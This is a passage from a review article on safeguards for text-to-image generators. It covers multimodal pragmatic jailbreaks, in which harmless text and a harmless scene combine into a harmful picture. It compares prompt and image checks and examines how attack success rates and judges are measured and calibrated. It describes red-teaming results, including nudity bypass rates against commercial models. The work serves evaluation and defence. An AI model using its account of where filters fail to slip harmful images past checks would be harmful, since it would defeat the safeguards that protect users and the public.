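Some pictures pass both checks because each check covers only part of the meaning. A photograph of cracked ice on a lake is harmless, and so are the words "safe for skating". But a picture that shows those words on a sign beside the ice could get someone killed. An image classifier that recognises objects labels the picture a winter landscape, and a text classifier that screens for dangerous language flags nothing.

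In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested nine generators on this kind of harm. They named it after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context affects meaning. GPT-4 wrote prompts that each described a scene and text to appear in it. The researchers removed prompts in which either part was unsafe by itself and kept the most harmful combinations. The final 1,400 prompts covered hate speech (500), physical harm (400), fraud (300) and pornography (200).

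The share of harmful pictures ranged from 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion to 69.1% for OpenDalle, an open model. DALL-E 3 reached 68.2%, counting only the pictures that OpenAI's filters let through. Those filters passed 76.9% of its pictures, so about 52% of all prompts would have shown the user a harmful picture.

These rates are rough because the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with human labels on only 74% of a sample of 482 pictures and wrongly called about 24% of the safe ones harmful. If that error rate applied to every generator, one that never drew anything harmful would still score about 24%. Safe Latent Diffusion scored far below that, so the error rate must differ between generators. The large gap between the top and bottom of the list is probably real, but differences of a few points mean little.

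Safe Latent Diffusion has a low rate of harmful combinations mainly because it spells badly. Liu and colleagues used software to read the text in the pictures, and this text matched parts of the requested text 3% of the time for Safe Latent Diffusion, 48% for OpenDalle and 50% for DALL-E 3. Generators that could write legibly tended to produce more harmful combinations. Poor spelling no longer offers much protection because newer systems write much better, and OpenAI advertises dense text as a strength of ChatGPT Images 2.0.

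To test prompt filters, Liu and colleagues added 5,600 safe prompts, most of which resembled the harmful ones in one of their two parts, so a filter that passed everything would be right 80% of the time. Word lists, a text-similarity measure, two language models and OpenAI's moderation service scored between 72.8% and 80.3%. A filter could also score 80% by catching half of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocking an equal number of safe ones, so accuracy alone doesn't show how many violations a filter caught, but the filters were of little use either way. The image classifiers did slightly better. Q16, the best of the three overall, was right for 61% to 65% of pictures, depending on the category, while passing everything or blocking everything, whichever was better, was right for 58% to 62%.

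Asking language models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, classified about 71% of prompts correctly at best. After training on examples of this harm, Latent Guard reached 80%, which is no better than approving every prompt. Filtering the generator's training data would not prevent the problem either, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because a generator can combine a scene and a phrase that it learned from separate, harmless pictures.

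Liu and colleagues attribute the failures largely to filters that check only text or only images. This explanation is convincing for the image classifiers, which were not built to read a sign and relate it to the scene, but less so for the prompt filters, because the prompt contained both the scene and the words. A language model with a better grasp of the situation could in principle infer the harm from the prompt alone, and the models tested are now old. The study does show that using a weak text filter followed by a weak image filter achieves little when both miss the harm for the same reason, so at least one check has to consider the words and the scene together.

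### Uploaded photographs

When a user uploads a photograph to edit, the request consists of a prompt *p* and a picture *u*, and the generator produces G(p, u, r). The prompt check in the failure condition becomes C(p, u), which must assess the two inputs together. "Add handcuffs and a police officer" is a reasonable edit to a still from a student film, but the same prompt applied to a holiday photo of a neighbour produces a fake arrest, even though neither photograph is objectionable before the edit.

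The uploaded image can itself be illegal. OpenAI uses hash matching to compare uploads with known abuse images from its own child safety team and from the library of Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-protection technology. It also runs Thorn's classifier to find unknown abuse images. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, notes that NCMEC also offers lists of known AI-generated CSAM. Hash matching can therefore stop someone from uploading a known generated image as the starting point for another.

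Ordinary photographs of children need a different rule because their harm lies in what the user might do with them. When OpenAI launched 4o image generation, it did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children. It enforced this with a classifier that sorted uploads into "no realistic person", "realistic adult" and "realistic child", and labelled a picture "realistic child" if it showed both an adult and a child. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the realistic children but only 78% of the realistic adults, and a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children did not belong there. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs. About 3% of the children's pictures still got past this check and had to be caught by later ones.

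Newer features add more inputs. Images 2.5 accepts sketches and templates. Images 2.6, which OpenAI announced on 4 November 2026, can store reference images for reuse, according to ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). Checking a reference photo only at upload would miss a harmful edit requested a week later, so the system has to evaluate the stored photo again with every new prompt. Images 2.6 also makes animated GIFs from a prompt or a picture. An animation can show an action that no single frame contains, so the final check should cover the sequence as well as the frames.

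### Would an image check be enough?

There is a good case for checking only the image, since the harm usually comes from the picture, which is therefore the most direct evidence of a violation. This also avoids blocking a harmless picture merely because its prompt sounded suspicious. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, the image check caught more violations than the prompt check in both modes.

But the prompt check caught many of the violations that the image check missed. In standard mode, dropping the prompt check would have raised the number of undetected violations from 27 to 87, or from 0.9% to 2.8% of the images. In thinking mode, it would have raised the number from 58 to 107. A better image check could close part of this gap. One that caught 96% of violations by itself would match the two checks together in standard mode.

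Better image recognition doesn't help with facts that are missing from the pixels, such as whether the person in a picture consented. The prompt sometimes supplies them, as when a user writes that the woman in the photo is a former girlfriend and must not find out. An operator could include the prompt in the image check, which is probably the best design for such cases, but the check would then no longer rely on the picture alone.

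### Would a prompt check be enough?

Refusing prompts saves little compute on ordinary traffic, although the usual argument for a prompt check is that it takes little compute to run and each refusal avoids generating a picture. If 1% of a million requests violate the rules and the prompt check catches 77% of them, the operator avoids 7,700 generations, less than 1% of the total. Leaving out the image check would save more, because that check has to examine every picture.

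Without the image check, the prompt check in OpenAI's test would have let through 156 violations in standard mode instead of 27, and 242 in thinking mode instead of 58. Some of these prompts may not have revealed the harm, and a stricter threshold on the prompt check would not reliably catch those. It would also block more legitimate requests.

The argument from illegality is stronger. In many countries, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even if no user ever sees it. An image check runs only after the operator's computers have made the picture. Only a safeguard that acts before or during generation can prevent that, so the operator should accept a high rate of over-refusal at the prompt check for this content. The image check is still necessary because it is the last chance to keep the picture from the user when the prompt check misses a request.

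## Measuring whether safeguards work

An operator has to test the whole system to learn how often forbidden pictures get past the checks. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a violation according to the judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes it as the standard metric across the literature, but warns that a score belongs to one test session and may not be reproducible. For example, OpenAI reported in the card published with ChatGPT Images 2.0 that 0.87% of the images in standard mode were violations that both checks missed. When OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again in September 2026 as a baseline for version 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. A different set of prompts could by itself explain the gap, so the increase doesn't show that the product became less safe.

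### Prompts, pictures and refusals

If a tester makes *k* pictures from each of N prompts, a common definition is

ASR = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ maxⱼ J(yᵢⱼ) ≥ t ]

where J(yᵢⱼ) is the judge's score for picture *j* from prompt *i*, *t* is the threshold for a violation, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. One bad picture makes the whole prompt a success, so the rate rises with *k*, as it does for a user who keeps repeating a prompt. Dividing the bad pictures by all the pictures gives a lower figure. Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, a preprint from the AI security firm White Circle, give both figures for one run: 6.7% of the prompts succeeded, but only 2.9% of the pictures were violations.

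The failure rate also depends on whether refused prompts are counted. Suppose a system refuses 800 of 1,000 prompts and draws one picture for each of the rest, 20 of which are forbidden. The rate is 2% of prompts or 10% of pictures. The 2% describes the whole system, while the 10% describes what happens once the prompt check has failed. The refusal rate alone is a poor substitute for either figure. In adversarial tests by XSafeAI, Seedream 4.5 refused more often than Nano Banana Pro, yet its worst-case share of safe results was 19.67%, compared with 54.00% for Nano Banana Pro.

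Headlines often omit the denominator. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), a press release from a company that sells detection of AI-generated content, covers 16 models. The 92% is the share of attempts that succeeded, 69 of 75. Every model produced at least one fake document, so the share of models would have been 100%.

### The rule and the settings

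An attack's measured success rate also depends on what the classifier counts as forbidden. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) tested one collection of prompts with three of the image classifiers from the earlier comparison. For the prompts about bias, the success rate was 31% with NudeNet, 6% with Q16 and 41% with Stable Diffusion's filter. NudeNet detects only nudity, so its 31% can't be a measure of bias. The choice of classifier also changed how groups of prompts ranked. One group had the highest rate with NudeNet, 51%, but the lowest rates with the other two classifiers, 12% and 1.5%.

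The operator's settings matter just as much. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested one attack method on an open model with an added moderation filter. With the same generator, the attack succeeded 13% of the time when the filter was lenient and 0% when it was strict.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) therefore recommends that testers define exactly what they are estimating before they compare rates, and that they choose prompts for which compliance would be a violation. Red-teamers who only want to show that a failure is possible don't need either step, because a single forbidden image is enough to show it.

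### How a judge can triple the rate

Suppose a test produces 1,000 pictures and 30 of them are violations, a true rate of 3%. The judge has a recall of 95% and a precision of 33%. It catches 28.5 of the 30 violations on average, but these make up only a third of its flags, so it flags about 28.5 / 0.33 = 86 pictures. The tester reports 8.6%. In general,

measured rate = true rate × recall / precision

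The other 58 flags fall on clean pictures, about 6% of the 970. This judge would still flag about 6% of the pictures from a system that never broke the rules. The false flags also make improvements look smaller. If the operator halves the number of violations to 15, the judge flags about 73 pictures instead of 86, so a 50% reduction looks like a 15% reduction.

A tester who knows the judge's recall R and false positive rate *f* can recover the true rate from the measured rate *m*:

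true rate = (m − f) / (R − f)

In the example, this gives (0.086 − 0.060) / (0.95 − 0.060), or about 3%. But the correction is very sensitive to *f* when violations are rare. If the tester believed that *f* was 7% instead of 6%, the answer would be 1.8%.

Precision measured on one set of pictures doesn't carry over to another. The 95% and 33% come from testing InternVL2, a vision-language model, on possible nudity from GPT-Image-2. In that sample, 21 of 64 pictures were violations, and the published percentages imply that InternVL2 also flagged about 40 of the 43 clean ones. With the same false positive rate, it would flag more than 900 of the 1,000 pictures. That estimate is probably too high, since the sample came from attempts to produce nudity and many of the clean pictures were likely near misses. A tester needs a calibration sample that resembles the test pictures.

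### Calibrating judges against people

Researchers calibrate a judge by comparing its decisions with human labels. Kharlapenko and colleagues labelled about 1,300 generated images as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and counted only the last group as violations. They wrote strict criteria for each kind of content and gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored each image from 0 to 1. The table compares this judge with judges from earlier research on images that might show nudity. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

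| Judge | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the new criteria | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% | 56% / 91% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% | 29% / 95% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 63% / 57% | 28% / 77% |
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% | 17% / 5% |
| Q16 | 27% / 57% | 80% / 19% | 22% / 9% |

NudeNet missed most violations, while InternVL2 caught most of them but also wrongly flagged a large number of harmless images. Some results are based on very few cases. For example, Q16's 80% precision for GPT-Image-2 means that four of its five flags were correct.

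Even the best judge in the table was wrong about at least a third of the pictures it flagged, and its results were sensitive to the threshold. On a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 pictures, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 increased precision from 59% to 100% but cut recall from 77% to 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 gave no verdict on roughly four in ten sexual images, and a tester who counted those as safe would overestimate how well the safeguard works.

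The human labels are uncertain too. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, suicide and hate, with hate the lowest. The annotators had only minimal guidance on ambiguous cases, such as a red liquid that may be blood or paint. They were also members of the author team. White Circle sells AI security, so it benefits commercially if the big image generators show high failure rates and competing test methods find low ones. The labels would have been much more convincing if they came from outside annotators who didn't know which model or method had produced each picture.

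Independent checks support the finding that commonly used judges are unreliable. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with labels that two people had agreed on for 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched those labels on 59.0% of the images (random guessing would match 50%), the Unsafe Diffusion classifier on 73.5%, and OpenAI's moderation service on 89.2%. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* found that classifiers including GPT-4o and Gemini misjudged 4.1% to 36% of the nude and sexual images in a synthetic dataset that varied the surrounding scene.

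One response is to compare systems instead of estimating precise violation rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which isn't specific to image generation, uses a group of judges that miss 16.4% of violations and wrongly flag 37.9% of safe responses. It grades each system relative to a fixed reference, using the same judges for both. If the judges' error rates are the same for both, the measured gap in violation rates is 0.836 − 0.379 = 46% of the true gap, and the ranking doesn't change. But the error rates may differ. In White Circle's data, Gemini caught 71% of violations from GPT-Image-2 and 91% from Nano Banana 2, enough to make Nano Banana 2 appear to produce about 28% more violations even if the two models produced the same number.

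### Earlier success rates, scored again

Kharlapenko and colleagues re-ran several earlier attack methods and scored the pictures with the calibrated judge. One method's success rate was 100% with its original judge and 0% with the calibrated one. Another method's successes fell from 55 of 75 prompts to 5. For a method tested on DALL·E 3, the original result was 17 successes among 33 prompts (52%), while the result with the calibrated judge was 3 violations among 990 pictures (0.3%).

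That last comparison overstates the fall, because the denominator changed from prompts to pictures. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the rate per prompt could be as high as 9%, which is still a steep drop from 52%.

Three other methods scored between 92% and 100% on open models, close to their published results, but 0% on DALL·E 3 after human review. DALL·E 3 is a harder target than a bare open model, and OpenAI may have changed its safeguards since the original papers. White Circle also had to rebuild some methods without their code or training data, which may have made them less effective. These factors explain more of the gap than the judge does. The published rates, which reach 86% for DALL·E 3, are therefore a bad guide to current products, but the near-zero results don't prove that all of those rates were wrong when researchers first measured them.

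### White Circle's rates for nudity

White Circle's own prompts produced the following rates for female nudity, with three pictures per prompt. The human-confirmed column counts a prompt only if people labelled at least one of its pictures as an explicit violation.

| Model | According to Gemini | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

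Human review removed between a third and nearly half of the apparent successes. It may also have missed some real ones, because people mainly checked pictures that Gemini had flagged, and Gemini failed to flag 30% of the DALL·E 3 violations in the calibration sets.

Infobae and other outlets reported that 13% of attempts succeeded, but that is the share of prompts that worked. If each successful DALL·E 3 prompt produced one picture with nudity out of three, the rate per picture was 4.4%. The prompt rate, 13.3% before rounding, also covers only the final stage of testing; the confirmed rate for the earlier stage was 5.2%. Ordinary users would see a far lower rate than in either stage, because these prompts were deliberate attempts to get nudity.

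At three pictures per prompt, the final stage covered roughly 500 prompts per model. That gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 5% for GPT-Image-2 and about 11% to 17% for DALL·E 3. The true uncertainty is larger if many of the prompts resemble one another. The ranking of the two models seems fairly reliable, but the decimals in their percentages do not.

For other content, the researchers usually multiplied the violation rate based on Gemini's judgments by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. This lowered Nano Banana 2's rate for graphic violence from 54.9% to 20.9%. The adjustment corrects for false alarms but not for violations that Gemini missed, and it applies a per-picture precision to a per-prompt rate. The adjusted rate is better than the raw one, but treating it as human-confirmed would be misleading.

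### How T2I-RiskyPrompt builds its test set

A shared set of prompts lets researchers test many systems in the same way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, began with 12,251 prompts for content that seven companies and platforms restrict. They took many from existing collections and had GPT-4o write others, including descriptions of copyrighted characters in pictures from the web. The rest of the work had five steps:

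1. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts in clear, fluent language.
2. The researchers removed near-duplicates, meaning any prompt with a CLIP similarity above 0.8 to another.
3. GPT-4o assigned each prompt to one or more of 14 categories, and people checked the result.
4. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX generated pictures from each prompt, and people removed the prompts whose pictures didn't show the intended content.
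5. People wrote down which visible elements made each remaining picture a violation.

This left 6,432 prompts. By the researchers' measure, 74% of the pictures from these prompts were risky, compared with 32% for I2P. The written reasons also make judging easier. For each prompt, a small vision-language model receives a description of the elements to look for and decides whether the picture contains them. It was right 91.8% of the time. But because it checks only for those elements, it can miss unexpected violations, such as nudity in a picture that was supposed to infringe a trademark.

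The main measure is the share of prompts that produce at least one risky picture out of two. Without added defences, it ranged from 77.4% for PixArt to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable generators tend to be riskier. Stable Diffusion 3 scored high partly because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on it or on FLUX. But HiDream, which wasn't used to select the prompts, also supports the conclusion. It scored 90.3%, well above Stable Diffusion 1.4's 79.0%.

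The prompts' clear wording also affects tests of safeguards, though less obviously. With a word list in front of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the risk fell from 79.0% to 11.9%, a far better result than in JailbreakDiffBench, where a word list caught 15.6% of harmful prompts. The researchers had written this list for the benchmark's categories, and prompts that plainly name the requested content are the easiest for a list to catch. Two image classifiers left the risk at 51.0% and 66.2%, but the comparison doesn't show that operators should prefer word lists to image checks. The filter test also contains no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure over-refusal.

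The benchmark's rules can differ from an operator's. For example, the benchmark counts a recognisable cartoon of Donald Trump as politically sensitive, while OpenAI allows many pictures of adult public figures. An operator would have to remove the categories where the rules differ before using the total as a failure rate.

### How a fixed test set ages

Once a test set is public, an operator can block its prompts or train a classifier on them. The score then improves even if the system remains just as vulnerable to new wording. Suppose 10% of the published prompts produce a forbidden image, as do 10% of comparable unpublished prompts. If the operator's fix stops nine in ten of the successful published prompts but only two in ten of the successful unpublished ones, the failure rate falls to 1% on the test set but only to 8% on the unpublished prompts.

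In one real case, Mindgard's ChatGPT prompt still worked with small changes after OpenAI's fix. Kharlapenko and colleagues likewise report that operators often patch human-written prompts that used to work.

A prompt set can also become outdated without any patch. T2I-RiskyPrompt kept prompts that worked on two particular generators, so it may lack prompts that would work only on a newer one. It also reuses material from older public collections, which developers may already have used to train their safeguards.

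An old set of test prompts is still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened a known vulnerability. To estimate how a system handles new attacks, testers need prompts that the operator hasn't seen, and they need to replace them regularly. Publishing scores for both the old and new prompts would show how much of an improvement is limited to familiar prompts.

### Are the newer models safer?

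OpenAI and White Circle report opposite trends in how often safeguards fail on OpenAI's newer image models. After its preprint, White Circle tested newer models and found that they failed more often. EURweb reports that the failure rate rose from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. In OpenAI's card, the share of prompts that ended with an unsafe image reaching the user fell from 1.64% for Images 2.0 to 1.41% for Flare and 1.09% for Sunburst, the other model in Images 2.5.

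| | White Circle | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | nudity | nine policy areas |
| Prompts | adapted to the target | fixed set |
| Counting | success if any of three pictures is a violation | one final outcome per prompt |
| Judge | model calibrated against human labels | automated policy labels |
| Older model | 3.3% | 1.64% |
| Flare | 7.8% | 1.41% |

OpenAI's rates also fell for sexual prompts alone, from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare and 0.52% for Sunburst, so the difference in content doesn't explain the disagreement.

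But OpenAI's evidence for a decline is weak. By its own statistical test, none of the differences in unsafe images shown is significant. The percentages for sexual prompts fit a set of 193, in which Images 2.0 would have failed four times, Flare twice and Sunburst once. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which counts only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. Even if Sunburst's one failure was also among the four, only three prompts would count, all in Sunburst's favour, and chance alone would produce a split that one-sided 25% of the time. The share of prompts that led to a safe picture did change significantly, rising from 75.2% to 77.0% for Sunburst and 79.4% for Flare.

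White Circle's increase looks too large to be chance if the new test had about as many prompts as the old one. With 500 prompts, a rate of 7.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 10%, which is above GPT-Image-2's interval of 2% to 5%. It is less clear whether people confirmed the new violations. If the 7.8% and 20.7% are Gemini's scores, they should be compared with Gemini's earlier 5.1% and 15.8%, which makes the increases smaller.

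Both results could be correct. OpenAI's safeguards may have improved against the kinds of prompt in its fixed set while the new models became easier to exploit with prompts adapted to them. White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers prioritized capability over safety. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* points out that neither explanation has been proven yet. The first explanation is consistent with the results of T2I-RiskyPrompt, although those come from open models without a product's safeguards.

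The two tests may also have accessed the models differently. White Circle used a public API, where GPT-Image-2 has a default and a more permissive moderation level, and chose the default for its main results. OpenAI tested what it calls its end-to-end safety system. The access method can affect the results. AI or Not reports that ChatGPT refused to make identity documents for minors in the consumer app but complied through the API.

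A joint test could settle most of this. An independent group would run the old and new models in the same week, through the same interface and with the same settings. It would use one set of prompts that neither company had seen, and another that testers had adapted to each model with an equal budget. Annotators who didn't know which model had made each picture would label all the flagged pictures and a random sample of the rest, so that missed violations counted too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.07% to 0.52%, a tester using separate prompts for each model would need roughly 830 sexual prompts per model, about four times as many as the 193 in OpenAI's set.

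## What joint language and vision research would study

To settle the disagreement between OpenAI and White Circle, testers would need to understand how wording affects meaning and judge what a picture shows. The first skill belongs mostly to natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, and the second to computer vision.

### Who has called for it

Few researchers have explicitly asked the two fields to work together on safeguards for image generators, though several have asked for something similar. On the language side, Dong (2024), in the talk *Usefulness and safety Trade-offs in Language Models*, described images that disrupt a model's text and text that changes what Stable Diffusion draws. Dong also co-authored Shahgir and colleagues' study of swaps that work in one direction but not the other. Dong's stated aim in the talk was to motivate further research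 on such weaknesses, and the abstract doesn't include a proposal for how the two fields would divide the work.

The organisers of *The ART of Safety*, a workshop at a 2023 language conference in Bali, asked for shared data. They complained that companies and researchers did not systematically release their red-teaming results, so nobody could reliably compare the safety of different systems. The *Proceedings of the ART of Safety* (2023) include *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (Brack, Schramowski and Kersting, 2023), a report on Adversarial Nibbler. All three researchers also worked on Safe Latent Diffusion, which appeared at a vision conference, so some researchers already work in both fields.

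ICCV's *Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) was aimed at "the computer vision community", although its subject was systems that combine language with vision. The workshop's *Call for Papers* (SaFeMM-AI, 2025) invited work on defences, benchmarks and evaluation protocols, mainly for models that take in pictures and answer in text. A single tutorial at ICCV (2025) covered jailbreak prompts, altered images and attacks on the link between text and image embeddings. ICML's *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA)*, a workshop at a machine-learning conference, listed Stable Diffusion among its subjects and called for safeguards throughout development and deployment.

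Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make the clearest argument against the division in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*. They describe four largely disconnected lines of research, each with its own vocabulary, benchmarks and assumptions about attackers, and argue that a common framework would reduce duplicated work. But they surveyed diffusion models mainly as tools for attacking other systems, so their evidence about safeguards for image generators is indirect.

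### How the work is divided

In their 2024 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that earlier surveys of attacks and defences mostly covered either language or vision, along with a few other subjects such as federated learning. They chose papers from vision, machine-learning and security conferences and named no language conference. The omission reflects their selection as well as the field, since language conferences had begun to publish relevant work, including a 2024 paper by Wu and colleagues on POSI, a prompt rewriter.

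The benchmarks are similarly scattered across fields. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for less obvious harms in generated images, lists T2ISafety as a vision conference paper and UnsafeBench as a security conference paper. Adversarial Nibbler appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. A researcher who follows only one of these fields could easily miss most of the evidence on image safeguards.

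The two fields can also use the same word for different things. In diffusion research, "guidance" is the calculation that makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that in language-model safety it can refer to following instructions, which is unrelated.

Researchers can also miss an overlap when they use different terms for the same thing. In *Responsible Diffusion*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compare their survey with three earlier ones in a table. They mark one, evidently the survey by Zhang and colleagues, as not covering jailbreaks, which they define as altering a prompt or picture to evade a safety check. Zhang and colleagues cover such prompts at length but call them targeted attacks.

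### What each field would contribute

Six problems need both kinds of expertise.

| Problem | From language research | From vision research |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for prompts and pictures | rules precise enough to apply to a request | visible signs that a picture breaks a rule |
| Checks that read both together | what words imply in a given setting | the objects, people and writing in a picture |
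| Text encoders judged by their pictures | rewordings, misspellings and translations | what the generator draws from each one |
| Annotation across cultures | slang, idiom and translation | symbols, gestures and dress |
| Tests that adapt to the defence | new wordings with the same meaning | reliable labels for the resulting pictures |
| Joint reporting of safety and over-refusal | permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones | whether the permitted picture is correct |

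### One written policy

Operators usually write a single policy, but the prompt check and the image check may apply it differently. A rule against "glorifying violence" is equally hard to apply to a short prompt and a picture of a battlefield. Language researchers could find the phrases that readers interpret differently, and vision researchers could list the visible details that would show whether an image breaks the rule.

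One experiment would be to change a rule and test whether the prompt check and the image check both apply the new one. Suppose an operator that used to allow pictures of alcohol now forbids them, and a test set has 200 pairs in which both the prompt and the picture plainly include alcohol. The prompt check applies the new rule to 180 pairs and the image check to 120, with 110 in common. The checks disagree on (180 − 110) + (120 − 110) = 80 pairs, or 40%. This rate could not be calculated from their separate scores of 90% and 60% alone.

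Some of the parts exist. Zhang and colleagues attached written reasons to the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt, and OpenAI's monitor examines both the request and the picture. Neither team has published results for this kind of rule-change test, so it is unclear how quickly either system could adapt to a new policy.

### Reading the words and the picture together

The earlier example of a sign reading "safe for skating" beside cracked ice could be extended into a small test that pairs each of two phrases, "safe for skating" and "no skating", with each of two scenes, cracked ice and a solid indoor rink. Of the four combinations, only "safe for skating" with cracked ice is dangerous.

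Consider a system in which a text classifier checks only the phrase, an image classifier checks only the scene, and a flag from either blocks the request. This system can block "safe for skating" on a picture of cracked ice only if one classifier flags the phrase or the other flags the ice. But flagging the phrase also blocks it at the rink, and flagging the ice also blocks a warning sign on the lake. Requiring both flags would get all four cases right, but it would let through pictures that are forbidden regardless of their text, so the system needs a rule that depends on the combination of phrase and scene.

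A larger version would contain thousands of such sets of four and keep some phrases and scenes out of the training data, so a check that had only memorised dangerous combinations would fail on the new ones. Language researchers would write the phrases and explain what they imply in each setting, while vision researchers would vary the scenes and make sure the writing is legible.

The prompts that Liu, Lai and colleagues collected could supply some of the material. OpenAI describes the joint analysis in ChatGPT Images 2.5 but does not give the figure this research needs, a separate score for harm that arises only from the combination of text and image.

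### Judging an encoder by its pictures

A change to a text encoder can protect the embeddings much more than the pictures. With LEAF, an encoder retrained by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, the drop in similarity between clean and altered captions after two character edits was 60% smaller, but the drop in how well the picture matched the caption was only about a quarter smaller.

Researchers should therefore compare encoders inside a complete generator. For each prompt, they would generate one picture with the old encoder and one with the new, keeping the starting noise and settings the same so that only the encoder differs. The prompts would include forbidden requests, rewordings of them in several languages, and permitted requests that use similar words. People would then judge whether the new encoder removed forbidden content and kept permitted content. CLIP should not be the judge, because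 it may share the weaknesses of the CLIP encoder being tested.

*SafeText* (2025) takes a step in this direction by aligning the text encoder for safety. It shows pictures generated from eight unsafe prompts with and without the change. These examples illustrate the effect, but eight prompts are too few to measure it. Safe-CLIP and AdvUnlearn also retrain the encoder, so a shared test could begin with existing encoders.

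### Whose judgment counts

A majority vote can discard a harm that only some people recognise. Suppose 20% of a pool of raters know that a gesture in a picture is an insult. Among five raters chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that at least one recognises it but only a 6% chance that at least three do. A dataset that keeps only the majority answer would nearly always label the picture safe.

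Adversarial Nibbler's labels show a similar pattern. At least one of the five raters marked a stereotype in 150 pictures, at least two in 22, and at least three in 3. Some of the marks made by only one rater may be mistakes, but Quaye and colleagues were right to publish all three counts, because the majority figure alone would have made the problem seem almost non-existent.

*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings from people with different backgrounds. Black raters agreed more closely with policy-based judgments about bias, while Latino and Latina raters disagreed more about explicit content. The study didn't collect demographic information about the raters who applied the policy, and it tested only fairly small open language models as stand-ins for different groups.

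An experiment on culture should separate disagreement between groups from disagreement within them. Researchers could ask people in several countries to rate the same prompts and pictures, with each prompt shown in its original language and in translation. They would then compare how often the groups' majority answers differ with how often they differ between random halves of a single group. If Nigerian and German raters differ no more than two random halves of the German group do, nationality explains little of the disagreement. Testing the translations separately would show whether people disagree about the picture or about a poorly translated prompt.

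More annotation can reveal disagreements about which images are unsafe, but the operator still has to decide whose view should prevail. Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024) report in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* that some participants in Sub-Saharan Africa considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because of local associations between cats and witchcraft. Blocking all such pictures would be absurd in a general product, but a warning might be reasonable in an app for young children in that region.

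### Tests that adapt to the defence

A fixed set of prompts shows how a safeguard handles familiar requests, but not how it handles an attacker who learns from each refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed's framework for comparing attacks includes the number of queries, success rate, transfer to other models, the naturalness of the text and the ability to evade defences. They also record how much the attacker knows. Tests of image safeguards should report all of these.

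The ranking of two safeguards can depend on how many attempts an attacker makes. Suppose safeguard A lets through a forbidden picture for 2% of targets on the first attempt and for 30% within a hundred attempts, while safeguard B does so for 4% and 10%. A does better in a single-attempt test, but B is much better against someone who tries a hundred times.

A fair experiment would give independent red teams equal time and queries against each safeguard. Only some teams would know how it works. The operator would leave the safeguard unchanged during the test, then receive the successful attacks privately. After the operator repaired it, new teams would attack it, since the original teams might repeat their earlier ideas.

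Some developers have tested their safeguards against attackers who know the defense, as Yang and colleagues did with GuardT2I, and White Circle adapted its prompts to commercial products. The field still lacks a repeated comparison by a group that sells neither the generator nor the safeguard.

### Reporting both kinds of error

*Keep It CALM* (2026), a paper on safeguards that act during generation, argues that researchers should judge them by what they suppress and by what they preserve, such as educational, medical, artistic and historical uses. Removing every wound from a generator's output would reduce gore, but it would also prevent the generator from illustrating wound care in a first-aid manual.

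Researchers could measure both errors by pairing each forbidden request with a permitted one that closely resembles it. For an operator that allows nude statues but not nude people, the pair could be a museum scene with a nude statue and the same scene with a nude visitor. The system succeeds on the pair only if it prevents the forbidden picture and correctly draws the permitted one. A system that refuses everything scores 0%, as does one that always draws what the user asks for.

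The pair score depends on whether a system's mistakes on forbidden and permitted requests fall in the same pairs, so the separate averages don't determine it. A system that handles 90% of each type correctly could get both requests right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of the pairs. At 60% on each, the range widens to between 20% and 60%.

OpenAI already reports safety and over-refusal together for some tests, including those of 4o image generation. Many academic comparisons, including the filter test in T2I-RiskyPrompt, still omit permitted requests. Adding them would be the easiest improvement on this list, because it needs no new safeguard and no access to a company's internal systems.

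### Adversarial Nibbler as a collaboration

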